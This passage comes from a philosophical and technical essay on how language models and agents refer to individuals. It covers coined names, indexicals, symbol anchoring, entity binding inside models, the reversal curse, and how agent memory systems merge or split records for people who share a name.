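The person who wrote the prompt could have intended the new name, whatever it turned out to be, to refer to whoever the surrounding text describes best. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a process that feeds a model random strings and by chance produces their prompt. They judge that the model's answer would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. Not everyone will share this judgement about such a strange case. In a more ordinary case, an agent may coin "Wobbly" for a server forty steps into a task, when the user has never heard of the server and has no intentions about what to call it.

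The remaining possible source of meaning is the reader, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising option for someone who denies that models have intentions. On Cappelen and Dever's version, a text gets the meaning that would give its interpreter the most knowledge. This correctly implies that words the wind happens to write in sand have no meaning, since they give nobody any knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn the next day's weather from the croak, so the theory seems to imply that the frogs are using a word. An agent's private notes raise a further problem, because their only reader may be the same agent in a later session.

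Someone could also accept that most of a model's text has meaning but deny that the names it coins refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this view, but it implies that the biography of Marion Starlight is partly meaningless, even though it reads as perfectly meaningful.

### Crediting the model with intentions, or with having a thing in mind

Lederman and Mahowald prefer an answer based on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if this hypothesis explains its behaviour well. They judge such an explanation by three criteria taken together:

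- **accuracy:** its predictions are mostly right;
- **power:** it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently;
- **tractability:** its predictions are easy to derive.

"The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but predicts little, because we can tell that the apple wants to fall only from its falling. "She wants coffee" is less accurate than a full account of someone's cells, but it is far easier to use and still predicts a good deal, such as that she will want less coffee after a large cup. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models are more like the coffee drinker. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may write that Lu teaches students and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what you told it. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it wrongly writes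 that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also put Lu's office in Cambridge. The hypothesis would fail if the model's answers about everything were wildly inconsistent.

If models have intentions in this sense, the standard theory of naming applies to them, and GPT-4 could have intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they don't take it to show that models are conscious.

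The strength of this evidence depends on how sure we are that the coined name refers. We observe only text that seems to be about Robespierre, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that readers only pretend such text has meaning, won't accept more than that. Agents offer better evidence than the biography because they act. Suppose an agent coins "Wobbly", apparently as a name for a particular server, then restarts that server, checks its logs and corrects a colleague who confuses it with another machine. The hypothesis that the agent intends the name for that server has then passed several independent tests.

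Jessica Pepp looks for an account of reference that doesn't require intentions. Her *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Donnellan's and Kripke's critiques of description theories. Devitt's *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025) places her among the philosophers who follow Donnellan and reject Kripke's view that a use of a name refers by tracing back to an introduction of that name. For Donnellan, reference depends on which thing the speaker has in mind. Pepp's *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (2016) separates Frege and Russell's idea that a name refers because the speaker is thinking of something from their idea that thinking of something requires a way to work out which thing it is. If we keep only the first idea, having a thing in mind can be a basic capacity that explains naming and doesn't itself depend on an intention to name anything.

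On such a view, "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre without an act of baptism, as long as the model had him in mind. But it is hard to say when a model has someone in mind. If it were enough that information from Robespierre shaped the output, a photocopier would have Shakespeare in mind when it copied his biography. Pepp's talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* instead treats a model's output as getting its meaning entirely from the language it uses, independently of anyone's beliefs and intentions. This works for "Peano", which is already in use as a name, but it is hard to see how it could work for a new name like "Marion Starlight".

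### Contact that lasts as long as the session

While acting, an agent can have a kind of contact with things that training doesn't provide. When it opens a file, the file's words enter its context window, and if someone had edited a line, the agent would have read the edited version. A camera frame depends in the same way on a cup in front of the camera. Training text gives a model only what people wrote about a thing, and what happens to the thing afterwards doesn't affect the model's weights unless developers retrain it.

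Some tool results are less direct than others. A staff directory's entry for Ana is testimony, because a colleague typed it, while a message from Ana is something she did herself. But a conversation puts the agent in contact with whoever is typing, who may not be the account's owner.

The agent can also change a thing and observe the result, for example by adding a line to a file and rereading the file. This lets it partly fill the role of Evans's producers, who know a name's bearer and supply new information about it. If an agent names a server that only it has dealt with, readers of its notes depend on it for the name's reference, much as most of us depend on Peano's colleagues for the reference of "Peano".

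This contact ends with the session. The harness starts the next session with an empty context window and may add some stored notes to it. A note about a user still has a causal history that leads back to that user, so it can meet a standard of acquaintance that accepts traces and testimony. But the agent can no longer check the note against her unless she writes again and something connects her new message to the note.

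### "This user" and "the file just opened"

While an agent is in contact with a thing, it can refer to it without a name, using an expression such as "this user", whose reference depends on the situation. In *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, Perry (1997) explains that "I" and "you" are indexicals, words whose designation shifts with the speaker, time or place. A demonstrative, such as "this" or "that", usually also needs something like a pointing gesture to settle which thing it designates. "The file just opened" is a description, but its reference also depends on the situation, because "just" means shortly before now.

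Perry argued in 1979 that some indexicals are irreplaceable when we explain what people do. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, he describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to fix the sack. He had come to believe "I am making a mess". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains an indexical. Similarly, a professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only on coming to believe that it starts now.

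A singular thought about the right person is not enough either. Perry imagines that there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle, and that he sees the messy shopper in them without recognising himself. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." He has a de re belief about John Perry, but it makes him push his cart faster rather than look in it. Perry concludes that we must distinguish what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will look in their own cart, although each has a belief about a different person.

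An agent can also look for the cause of a problem without realizing that it is the cause. Suppose it can't save a document because process 812 has locked it, so it sends that process's owner a series of complaints. Process 812 is a command that the agent itself started ten minutes earlier. The agent's record of what locked the document is accurate and refers to the right process, but the agent will keep complaining until it has some equivalent of the thought "that's mine".

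Ruth Millikan accepts that someone in a bear's path needs more than the thought that the person in the berry patch is in danger, but she denies that they need an indexical thought. *Now*, a paper about artificial agents, partly agrees and proposes to build indexicality into the interaction between reasoning and acting rather than into the language in which the agent represents its beliefs. Language-model agents often work this way. The model writes a reply and the harness sends it to whoever is in the current conversation, so the model doesn't have to represent that person for the reply to reach them.

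An indexical in the memory store causes trouble because what it refers to can change between saving and reading. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the state he fell asleep in and so falsely believes that he is a young man. If an agent saves the note "This user prefers short replies" after talking to Ana and the harness loads it when Ben writes, the agent will apply it to Ben, because "this user" picks out whoever is there when the agent reads the note.

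### The bee I am chasing

The artificial intelligence researchers Agre and Chapman built this dependence on the situation into a program, which they describe in *Pengi* (1987). The program, also called Pengi, plays a video game in which the player controls a penguin that kicks ice cubes at hostile bees, and it does so without an explicit model of the game's world. As Agre and Chapman explain in *What are plans for?* (1988), a traditional program would give each bee a symbol, such as BEE-34, that always stood for the same bee. Pengi instead uses the representation *the-bee-I-am-chasing*, which picks out a bee by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing, so it can stand for different bees at different times. Agre and Chapman call this indexical-functional, or deictic, representation.

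They object that something has to connect each symbol like BEE-34 to the right object. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but it often takes work to tell apart blocks on a table, suitcases in an airport or cars in a car park, and any sort of background knowledge may help. Pengi avoids most of this work by looking. When it sees an ice cube next to the penguin and in line with a bee, with no other cube in between, it kicks the cube.

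At any one moment, what the program can see determines which bee *the-bee-I-am-chasing* refers to. Over time, the representation refers to whichever bee fills that role. If Pengi loses one bee and chases another, it comes to refer to the new bee. This is not an error, because killing any bee helps to win the game. An office agent that represents Ana only as *the-user-I-am-helping* works well while it is answering her questions. But it can't carry out an instruction next week to close the account of the user it helped today, because by then that representation will refer to someone else.

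### Keeping a symbol attached to an object

A robot that has to return to a particular object needs a representation that stays linked to it. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined this problem in general terms as anchoring, which means linking a symbol for a physical object to percepts of that object and maintaining the link over time. A percept is a set of measurements that the system takes to come from one object, such as a green region in a camera image.

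Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe a data structure called an anchor. At each time *t* it has three parts:

α(*t*) = (symbol, percept, signature).

The symbol denotes the object, the percept comes from observing it, and the signature is the current best estimate of its observable properties. The 2000 paper identifies three basic operations (find, track and reacquire), and the review's framework adds one for acquiring objects that nobody asked about:

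1. **Acquire.** If a percept matches no existing anchor, the system creates a new anchor with an arbitrary symbol.
2. **Find.** Given a symbol and a description, such as "cup-22" and the properties of a certain cup, the system looks for a match among its anchors and then among its current percepts. The match can be partial if the system hasn't yet observed some of the properties.
3. **Track.** As new percepts arrive, the system extends the anchor from an earlier time to the present, updating the signature but keeping the anchor.
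4. **Reacquire.** When the system observes the object again after a gap, it connects the new percept to the old anchor.

In one trial, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrolled corridors with rubbish bins in them. It created an anchor for each bin it saw, then drove up to the bin and stored its smell in the anchor. When the camera later produced new percepts of the same bins, the robot linked them to the existing anchors and so kept the smells. After someone removed one bin, the robot reduced a "life" value in that bin's anchor each time it failed to see the bin where it expected it, and deleted the anchor when the value ran out. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a hard problem, since it isn't clear in principle when a system should stop keeping an anchor for an object.

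Find works like a definite description, because any object with the right properties will do. Track is closer to what singular thought requires, because an anchor can stay with one bin while the bin's recorded properties change. Reacquiring is difficult because the robot must return to the same bin using only a description, and an identical bin in the same place would produce a false match. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues classify the ways anchoring can fail and have a robot plan further observations to recover, so their approach at least allows that a match can be wrong.

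### A file handle and a path

An agent can reach a file in both ways. A path, such as `/contracts/hartley.txt`, leads to whatever file is at that location when a program uses the path. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a number called a file handle. On Linux and similar systems, the handle keeps leading to that file until the program closes it, even if someone renames the file.

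Suppose an agent opens the Hartley contract, file A, and gets handle 7. While the agent is reading, Marta renames the file and saves a new contract, file B, under the old name.

| Event | The path leads to | Handle 7 leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens the contract | File A | File A |
| Marta renames it `hartley-old.txt` | Nothing | File A |
| Marta saves a new contract as `hartley.txt` | File B | File A |
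| The session ends and the handle closes | File B | Nothing |

If the agent now adds a clause through the handle, it changes the old contract. If it uses the path, it changes a document it has never read. The request determines which edit is a mistake. "Fix the typo in the contract you just read" is about file A, while "keep the Hartley contract up to date" is about whichever contract is current. Many tools for agents take a path and reopen the file at each call, so an agent can read A and edit B without any sign that they are different files. This can happen even if Marta doesn't rename anything, because some editors save a document by writing a new file and moving it to the old path.

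The handle resembles an anchor that the operating system tracks for the agent. It refers to the file that the program opened, even if the file's name or contents have since changed. But the number 7 identifies that file only within the program that holds the handle, and once the handle closes, the system can give 7 to the next file the program opens. A stored note that mentions "handle 7" therefore identifies the file no better than one that mentions "this file".

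In its next session, the agent has only the path and any notes it made on the contract's contents. The path now leads to B. To find A again, the agent has to search for a file that matches its notes, and if Marta has made a copy of the old contract, the copy will match them just as well.

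## Testing whether the model tracks an individual or a description

An agent that tracks the old Hartley contract should treat an exact copy as a different file, even though the agent's notes fit both equally well. An evaluator can use cases like this to test whether a representation tracks an individual or a description.

### What a singular representation should do

A singular representation should affect an agent's behaviour in three ways:

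- It keeps its subject when the descriptions change.
- It gathers news about its subject under one heading, even if the news arrives under different descriptions.
- It keeps two things apart even if the same description fits both.

An evaluator could test the office agent for these effects with short invented messages:

| Test | What the agent reads | Question | If it tracks Ana | If it goes by descriptions |
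| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed description | Ana Ruiz owns the Hartley contract and likes short replies. Marta then takes over the contract. | Who likes short replies? | Ana | Marta |
| Scattered news | Ana Ruiz designed the logo and lives in Lisbon. The logo's designer then moves to Porto. | Where does Ana live? | Porto | Lisbon |
| Namesakes | Two designers in Lisbon are called Ana Ruiz. One wrote on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The one who wrote on Monday leaves. | Should the other one keep her access? | Yes | No |
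| False credit | Ana Ruiz designed the logo. It then emerges that Ben did, and that Ana took the credit. Ana Ruiz is leaving. | Whose access should end? | Ana's | Ben's |

An agent could pass the changed-description test just by searching the notes for the string "Ana Ruiz". The same method would fail the namesake test, because both women's notes contain the name. The evaluator can also write a version in which Ana changes her surname halfway through.

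The false-credit test copies Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt. Models have probably been trained on a good deal of philosophy about that story, so asking a model whom a name refers to may only test what it has learned about Kripke. A better test would use new names and require the model to make a decision.

An agent might still pass the namesake test by using the description "the woman who wrote on Tuesday". Someone who thinks all reference works by description can always suggest another description, so the tests can only rule out particular ones. That is still useful if they rule out a risky one, such as "the owner of the Hartley contract".

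### Information and use

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. According to Millière and Buckner, a pattern of activations represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing (the information condition) and that information guides what the system does next (the use condition).

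Researchers test the information condition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some feature from a model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a case in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained on the model's activations predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

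A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. In Millière and Buckner's example, they remove the information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the model then produces verbs that don't agree with the subject, it had been using that information.

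The same methods can help explain an error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural", and shifting the activations toward "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. When an agent revokes the wrong Ana's access, an evaluator could use a similar test to learn whether the model had confused the two women or had distinguished them and then made a mistake in the directory.

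To find a representation of an individual, the evaluator has to vary how the texts describe that individual. If Ana is a designer in every text used to train the probe, the probe may have learned to detect designers. The probe should therefore also work on texts that describe Ana in new ways, including ways that fit another person named Ana. An intervention that replaces one Ana with the other should change everything the model outputs about her, including her city, account and preferences. If only the city changes, the researchers have altered a fact about Ana rather than whom the representation is about.

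### Linking a name to facts in the context window

Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, it has to link Bob to Thailand and keep him apart from France. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do it with binding identifiers:

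1. The model assigns an abstract identifier to each pair, such as 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand.
2. It adds the pair's identifier to the activations for the person.
3. It adds the matching identifier to the activations for the country.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose identifier matches his.

If the identifiers are vectors that the model simply adds, the activations for the two countries are

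France: *f*(France) + *b*(0)
Thailand: *f*(Thailand) + *b*(1),

where *f* encodes the country and *b* its identifier. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference *d* = *b*(1) − *b*(0) by averaging over many texts. They then added *d* to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. This gives France the identifier *b*(1) and Thailand the identifier *b*(0), so the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's identifiers should have the same effect, and swapping both sets should restore the original answers.

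The results for LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters, fit these predictions closely:

| Identifiers swapped | Accuracy of original answer, first person | Accuracy of original answer, second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above. An identifier of this kind links Alice's name to her country without adding any information about her, so it isn't another description of her. A mental file links a thinker's beliefs in much the same way.

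Later researchers interpret these identifiers as recording a pair's place in the order of the text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works poorly in longer lists and that models combine it with two other methods:

- **Positional:** the model finds the right group by its place in the list.
- **Lexical:** it finds the group that contains the name in the question.
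- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

Models need the pointer because they process text from left to right. When a model reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so it can't mark "Tim" with the drink. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to use "tea" to retrieve a pointer back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a swap in which each method would lead to a different answer. The original text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on both texts and copied its activations at the last token of the Ann question into its run on the Tim question.

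| What the copied activations carry | Answer the model should give |
| --- | --- |
| The place of Ann's pair, which is second | Jam, because Joe's pair is second in the original |
| The name "Ann" | Ale, which Ann loves in the original |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tea, the original answer |

The model might also have answered "pie" because the copied activations already contained the answer. To check this, the researchers changed the other text to say that Ann loves cod, a food the original never mentions. Copying the activations from just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying those from one layer later did. The earlier activations therefore held a pointer, and the original text contained nothing for it to point to.

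In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answers of a small Gemma model at the beginning and end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. There, the positional signal often led to neighbouring groups, and the other methods helped to correct it. To predict the model's answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = positional term + lexical term + pointer term.

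The positional term is a bell curve centred on the expected place in the list, and the curve is wider for places in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms adds to the score of only one group. The similarity between these scores and the model's distribution of answers was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for position alone. A similar mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

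Positional retrieval works like the description "the tenth person on the list", so an agent that relies on it could attribute to Ana the details of the person listed next to her. Lexical retrieval uses the name, so it can't by itself distinguish two people called Ana Ruiz. The pointer comes closest to a singular representation, because it leads to one occurrence of a word whatever else the text says. But finding a word in the context window doesn't establish that the word refers to anyone.

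### When the text reports a change

Models don't seem to revise their information about a thing the way Perry revises his card on a student. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. The model could either update its representation of all the boxes at once, or keep the original pairs and, when asked about Box R, retrieve what the text first put in Box S.

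The evidence favours the view that the model redirects the question. When Oh and Demberg copied activations from the end of the swap sentence in a different text, only the answer about one box was affected. Copying them from the point where the answer begins had a stronger effect and worked for all three boxes. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) were enough to answer with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. Three other Gemma and Llama models also redirected the question, though the details differed.

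*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with probes. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could read off the contents of the box in the question with nearly 0.9 accuracy (chance was about 0.5). Probes for the location of every object mentioned stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). A model can therefore pass a changed-description test without keeping an up-to-date record of anyone, because it can work out the answer when the question arrives.

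Tang and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to a namesake case. They found that after reading an instruction to remove an object from a box, the model marks the object's name as removed but doesn't effectively tie this mark to the box. This works if each name belongs to one object. But suppose Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. Removing the pill from Box 0 should leave Box 3 unchanged. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the pill in Box 3 in 56% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27%. Cancelling the mark inside the model restored the missing pill in roughly three-quarters of these failures, so the mark was probably the main cause.

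An agent with this weakness might read "Remove Ana Ruiz from the Porto project" and then leave the other Ana Ruiz out of the Lisbon team. Both models are far behind the best current ones, and the larger model made about half as many errors as the smaller one, so the percentages don't reliably show how often a current agent would make this mistake. The test is easy to repeat with people's names and a newer model.

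### Names the model knows from training

For famous people, a model can also draw on information in its weights. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

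One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name feature.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could even make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by weakening the attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

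These features meet the information and use conditions, but they indicate only whether the model can recall facts about a name. The same feature is active for a player and a city, so it can't show which individual the model is representing. A basketball player and a well-known computer scientist are both named Michael Jordan, and recognising the name doesn't determine which of them is meant. An agent that recognises the novelist Ana Ruiz's name could likewise confuse her with the colleague in Lisbon who shares it.

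### The reversal curse

If a model's weights stored facts by individual, the model should be able to use each fact in both directions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it described the person correctly 50% of the time but never produced the name from the description. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

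GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This was a less direct test, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

The failure doesn't occur when the fact is in the context window. An agent that has just loaded Ana's record can identify the Hartley contract from her name or Ana from the contract.

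The results look more like associations that work in one direction than like files on individuals or descriptions stored in the weights. If "Uriah Hawthorne" simply meant "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" to the model, going from the description to the name would be easy. Some reversals are also poor tests, because "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, knowing that Ana is a designer gives a model no reason to answer "Ana" when someone asks for a designer.

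Newer models still find reverse questions harder than direct ones, but much of the difficulty seems to be in recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in something like its original context, and as known if the model could also answer direct and reverse questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall without it, and helped most with reverse questions and obscure facts. When given multiple-choice options, models recognised the right answers to reverse questions as well as they did for direct questions.

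This is a good reason not to treat a failed reverse question as proof that a model has no unified knowledge of someone. People, too, sometimes recognise a name they can't recall. But reasoning carries a risk, since *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to give a false final answer.

Correct answers in both directions don't show that the model has one record, either. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. On facts about fictional celebrities, ordinary training left accuracy on reverse questions near zero, while this training raised it to 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45% for Gemma 3 4B. Both fell to zero if the training never required the model to predict the name or phrase that a reverse question asks for. The models' internal representations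 of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear step from one to the other. They concluded that the models had probably stored two entries. Their tests might have missed more complicated links, and both models are small.

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), editing a model to correct its answer to a direct question can also leave its answer to the reverse question unchanged. If both answers came from one record, correcting that record should change both.

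Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that with ordinary names, a model forms one representation of a person when it reads about them and a different one when it predicts their name, and doesn't connect the two. When they gave each individual its own single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens, an ordinary transformer learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (a score of 1 means the right answer always comes first). The single symbol seems to provide the missing connection.

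They also explain how similar names can interfere during learning. Let *a* and *b* be the model's representations of two people, and let *α* and *β* be the activation patterns that produce them. If *L* is the prediction error and *η* the size of a training step, the step changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −*η*‖*α*‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − *η*(*α*·*β*) ∂*L*/∂*b*.

The part with ∂*L*/∂*a* improves the model's representation of the person it is learning about. The part with ∂*L*/∂*b* comes from what it is learning about the other person and disappears only if the patterns don't overlap (*α*·*β* = 0). Two people with similar names tend to produce overlapping patterns, so learning about one can distort what the model has learned about the other. In experiments with a redesigned model that could reverse facts, performance fell as more individuals shared a first or last name.

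There is fair evidence that the weights of small models don't store one file per individual. The question is still open for the largest models, because Calderon and colleagues tested only those models' answers. An evaluator who needs an agent to keep facts about Ana together should rely on a record that the harness loads into the context window, and test how the model uses that record.

### Which outside thing the model tracks

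Suppose two people in Lisbon and two people in Porto play Othello and happen to make the same moves. A model will compute the same activations from either list of moves, and a probe will read the same position from them. If the list came from Lisbon, the activations are presumably about the board in Lisbon, but nothing inside the model distinguishes that board from the one in Porto.

Names work the same way. Two companies could each employ a woman named Ana Ruiz and send their agents identical messages about her. The binding identifiers and the results of every intervention would be the same in both agents, even though the agents would be dealing with different women. The identifiers would also work if someone had invented Ana Ruiz, just as a model can link Alice to France whether or not Alice exists.

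Millière and Buckner accept that probes and interventions don't by themselves show that a pattern can be correct or incorrect about something. Showing this also requires an account of what the pattern is supposed to track, which many philosophers base on the process that selected the pattern. Training might explain why a pattern has the function of tracking whichever person a text concerns, but it can't determine that this person is the Ana in Lisbon, because the model never encountered her in training. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they also leave open exactly what in the world the models represent.

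To find out which Ana an agent is tracking, an evaluator has to trace the text in the agent's context window to the person who wrote it or whom it describes. If that text came from a stored record, the evaluator also has to find the source of each line, since the model may faithfully link facts about two different women.

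## Checking stored records for two people in one file

A merged record mixes information about two or more people, such as two women called Ana Ruiz. To find one, an evaluator first needs to know when the memory system matches a new message to a person's existing record.

### Where a memory system decides who is who

Zep, a commercial memory service for agents, stores each message whole and also builds a graph from it. The graph's nodes stand for people, companies and other things, and its edges hold facts that connect them. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how a new message enters the graph:

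1. A language model reads the message along with the previous four and lists the people and things it mentions, always including the speaker.
2. The system searches the existing nodes for similar names and summaries.
3. A language model compares these candidates with the message and rules on whether the new name belongs to one of them.
4. If it does, the system updates that node's name and summary. Otherwise it creates a new node.
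5. The system adds the facts from the message. If a new fact contradicts an old one, it marks the old one as no longer valid.

Step 3 determines whose record the message enters. When the agent later needs information, Zep searches the graph and places the matching facts and summaries in the model's context window. These describe one Ana Ruiz, with no indication that there might be two.

Zep has since changed this process to make fewer model calls. According to Zep's *Graphiti Hits 20K Stars! + MCP Server 1.0* (November 2025), the software now looks first for a node with the same name, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, and calls a model only if simpler comparisons fail. For two people with the same full name, this seems to remove the step at which a model might have detected that the new Ana Ruiz works in a different city.

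The database company Neo4j also makes memory software for agents, and Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication* gives its scoring rule. The software first simplifies each name, so that "Dr. Ada Lovelace Jr." becomes "ada lovelace". (This discards the "Jr." that tells a child from a parent of the same name.) An exact match then scores 1.0. Most other pairs get a score based on three kinds of similarity:

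score = 0.45 × spelling + 0.40 × embedding + 0.15 × context.

The embedding is a list of numbers that represents the name. At 0.90 or above, the software merges the two. From 0.85 up to 0.90, it creates a new node and flags a possible duplicate for review. The surrounding text therefore has little effect when names differ and none when they match exactly.

*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a system that also considers which other people and things appear alongside a name, and how close together in time the mentions are. This should help distinguish people who share a name but have different contacts. Two Anas who email the same colleagues in the same week would still look alike to the system.

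The application, rather than the text, usually identifies the person talking to the agent. Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* explains that the application attaches identifiers such as a `user_id` to each memory, and that these are separate from the people mentioned in the text. Zep's *Customizing Graph Structure* allows only one user node in each user's graph and connects the speaker to it. This works well if everyone has their own account, but two people who share a login will share a record even if their names are completely different. This approach also does little to distinguish people who are only mentioned. In Neo4j's software, some methods for saving information accept a user identifier, but Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads* notes that the method for adding an entity doesn't.

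Since July 2026, Zep has let developers choose identity properties, such as an employee number, that it checks before names. If the values match, Zep merges the nodes even if the names differ. But according to Zep's *Prepare Data for Ingestion*, if the values differ, Zep goes on to compare names. Taken literally, this means two Ana Ruizes with different employee numbers could still end up in one node. An evaluator can check this by inventing two such people and sending Zep messages from each.

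### One person under two records

If the system misses a match, it keeps two records for one person. Frege's puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus, describes this situation. Goodsell's 2013 thesis *Mental Files* shows that the puzzle affects action and inference as well as belief. Suppose Thales wants to see Hesperus and believes he will see Phosphorus if he goes into the garden. He has no reason to go, even though Phosphorus is Hesperus. If he believes that Hesperus is bright and that Phosphorus is large, he can't immediately infer that something is both bright and large.

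An agent can fail in the same ways when it keeps two records for one person, such as "Ana Ruiz" and "A. Ruiz". It may have correctly recorded that Ana Ruiz is leaving and that A. Ruiz owns the Hartley contract, yet never conclude that the contract needs a new owner, even if every other line in both records is also true.

Early mental-file theorists proposed merging files as the remedy. According to Goodman, Michael Lockwood held that a speaker who says "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is in effect telling the hearer to merge two files. In Strawson's version, a machine prepares a new card with both names and all the information from the old cards, then throws the old cards away. The new card adds no fact about Venus, and it has fewer entries than the old cards combined because some were duplicates.

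The other remedy is to link the records and keep both. François Recanati favours this in most cases where someone learns that two files are about the same thing, because information can then pass between the files while they stay distinct. Memory software offers both remedies. Cognee, another memory system, deletes the duplicates when it merges records, and its guide warns that the operation is destructive and recommends a backup and a trial run. Neo4j's software can instead connect two nodes with an edge called `SAME_AS`. If Ana Ruiz and A. Ruiz turn out to be different people, someone can remove the edge and both records will still be intact.

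Zep deliberately errs towards keeping too many records. Its *How Graph Creation Works* argues that a wrong merge is hard to undo, whereas a search will often return both of a person's records anyway. This argument is good when the agent only has to answer questions, but weaker when the agent must act on everything the company holds on one person. If Ana asks the company to delete her data, an agent that finds only one of her two records will report success and leave the other in place.

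### Two people in one record

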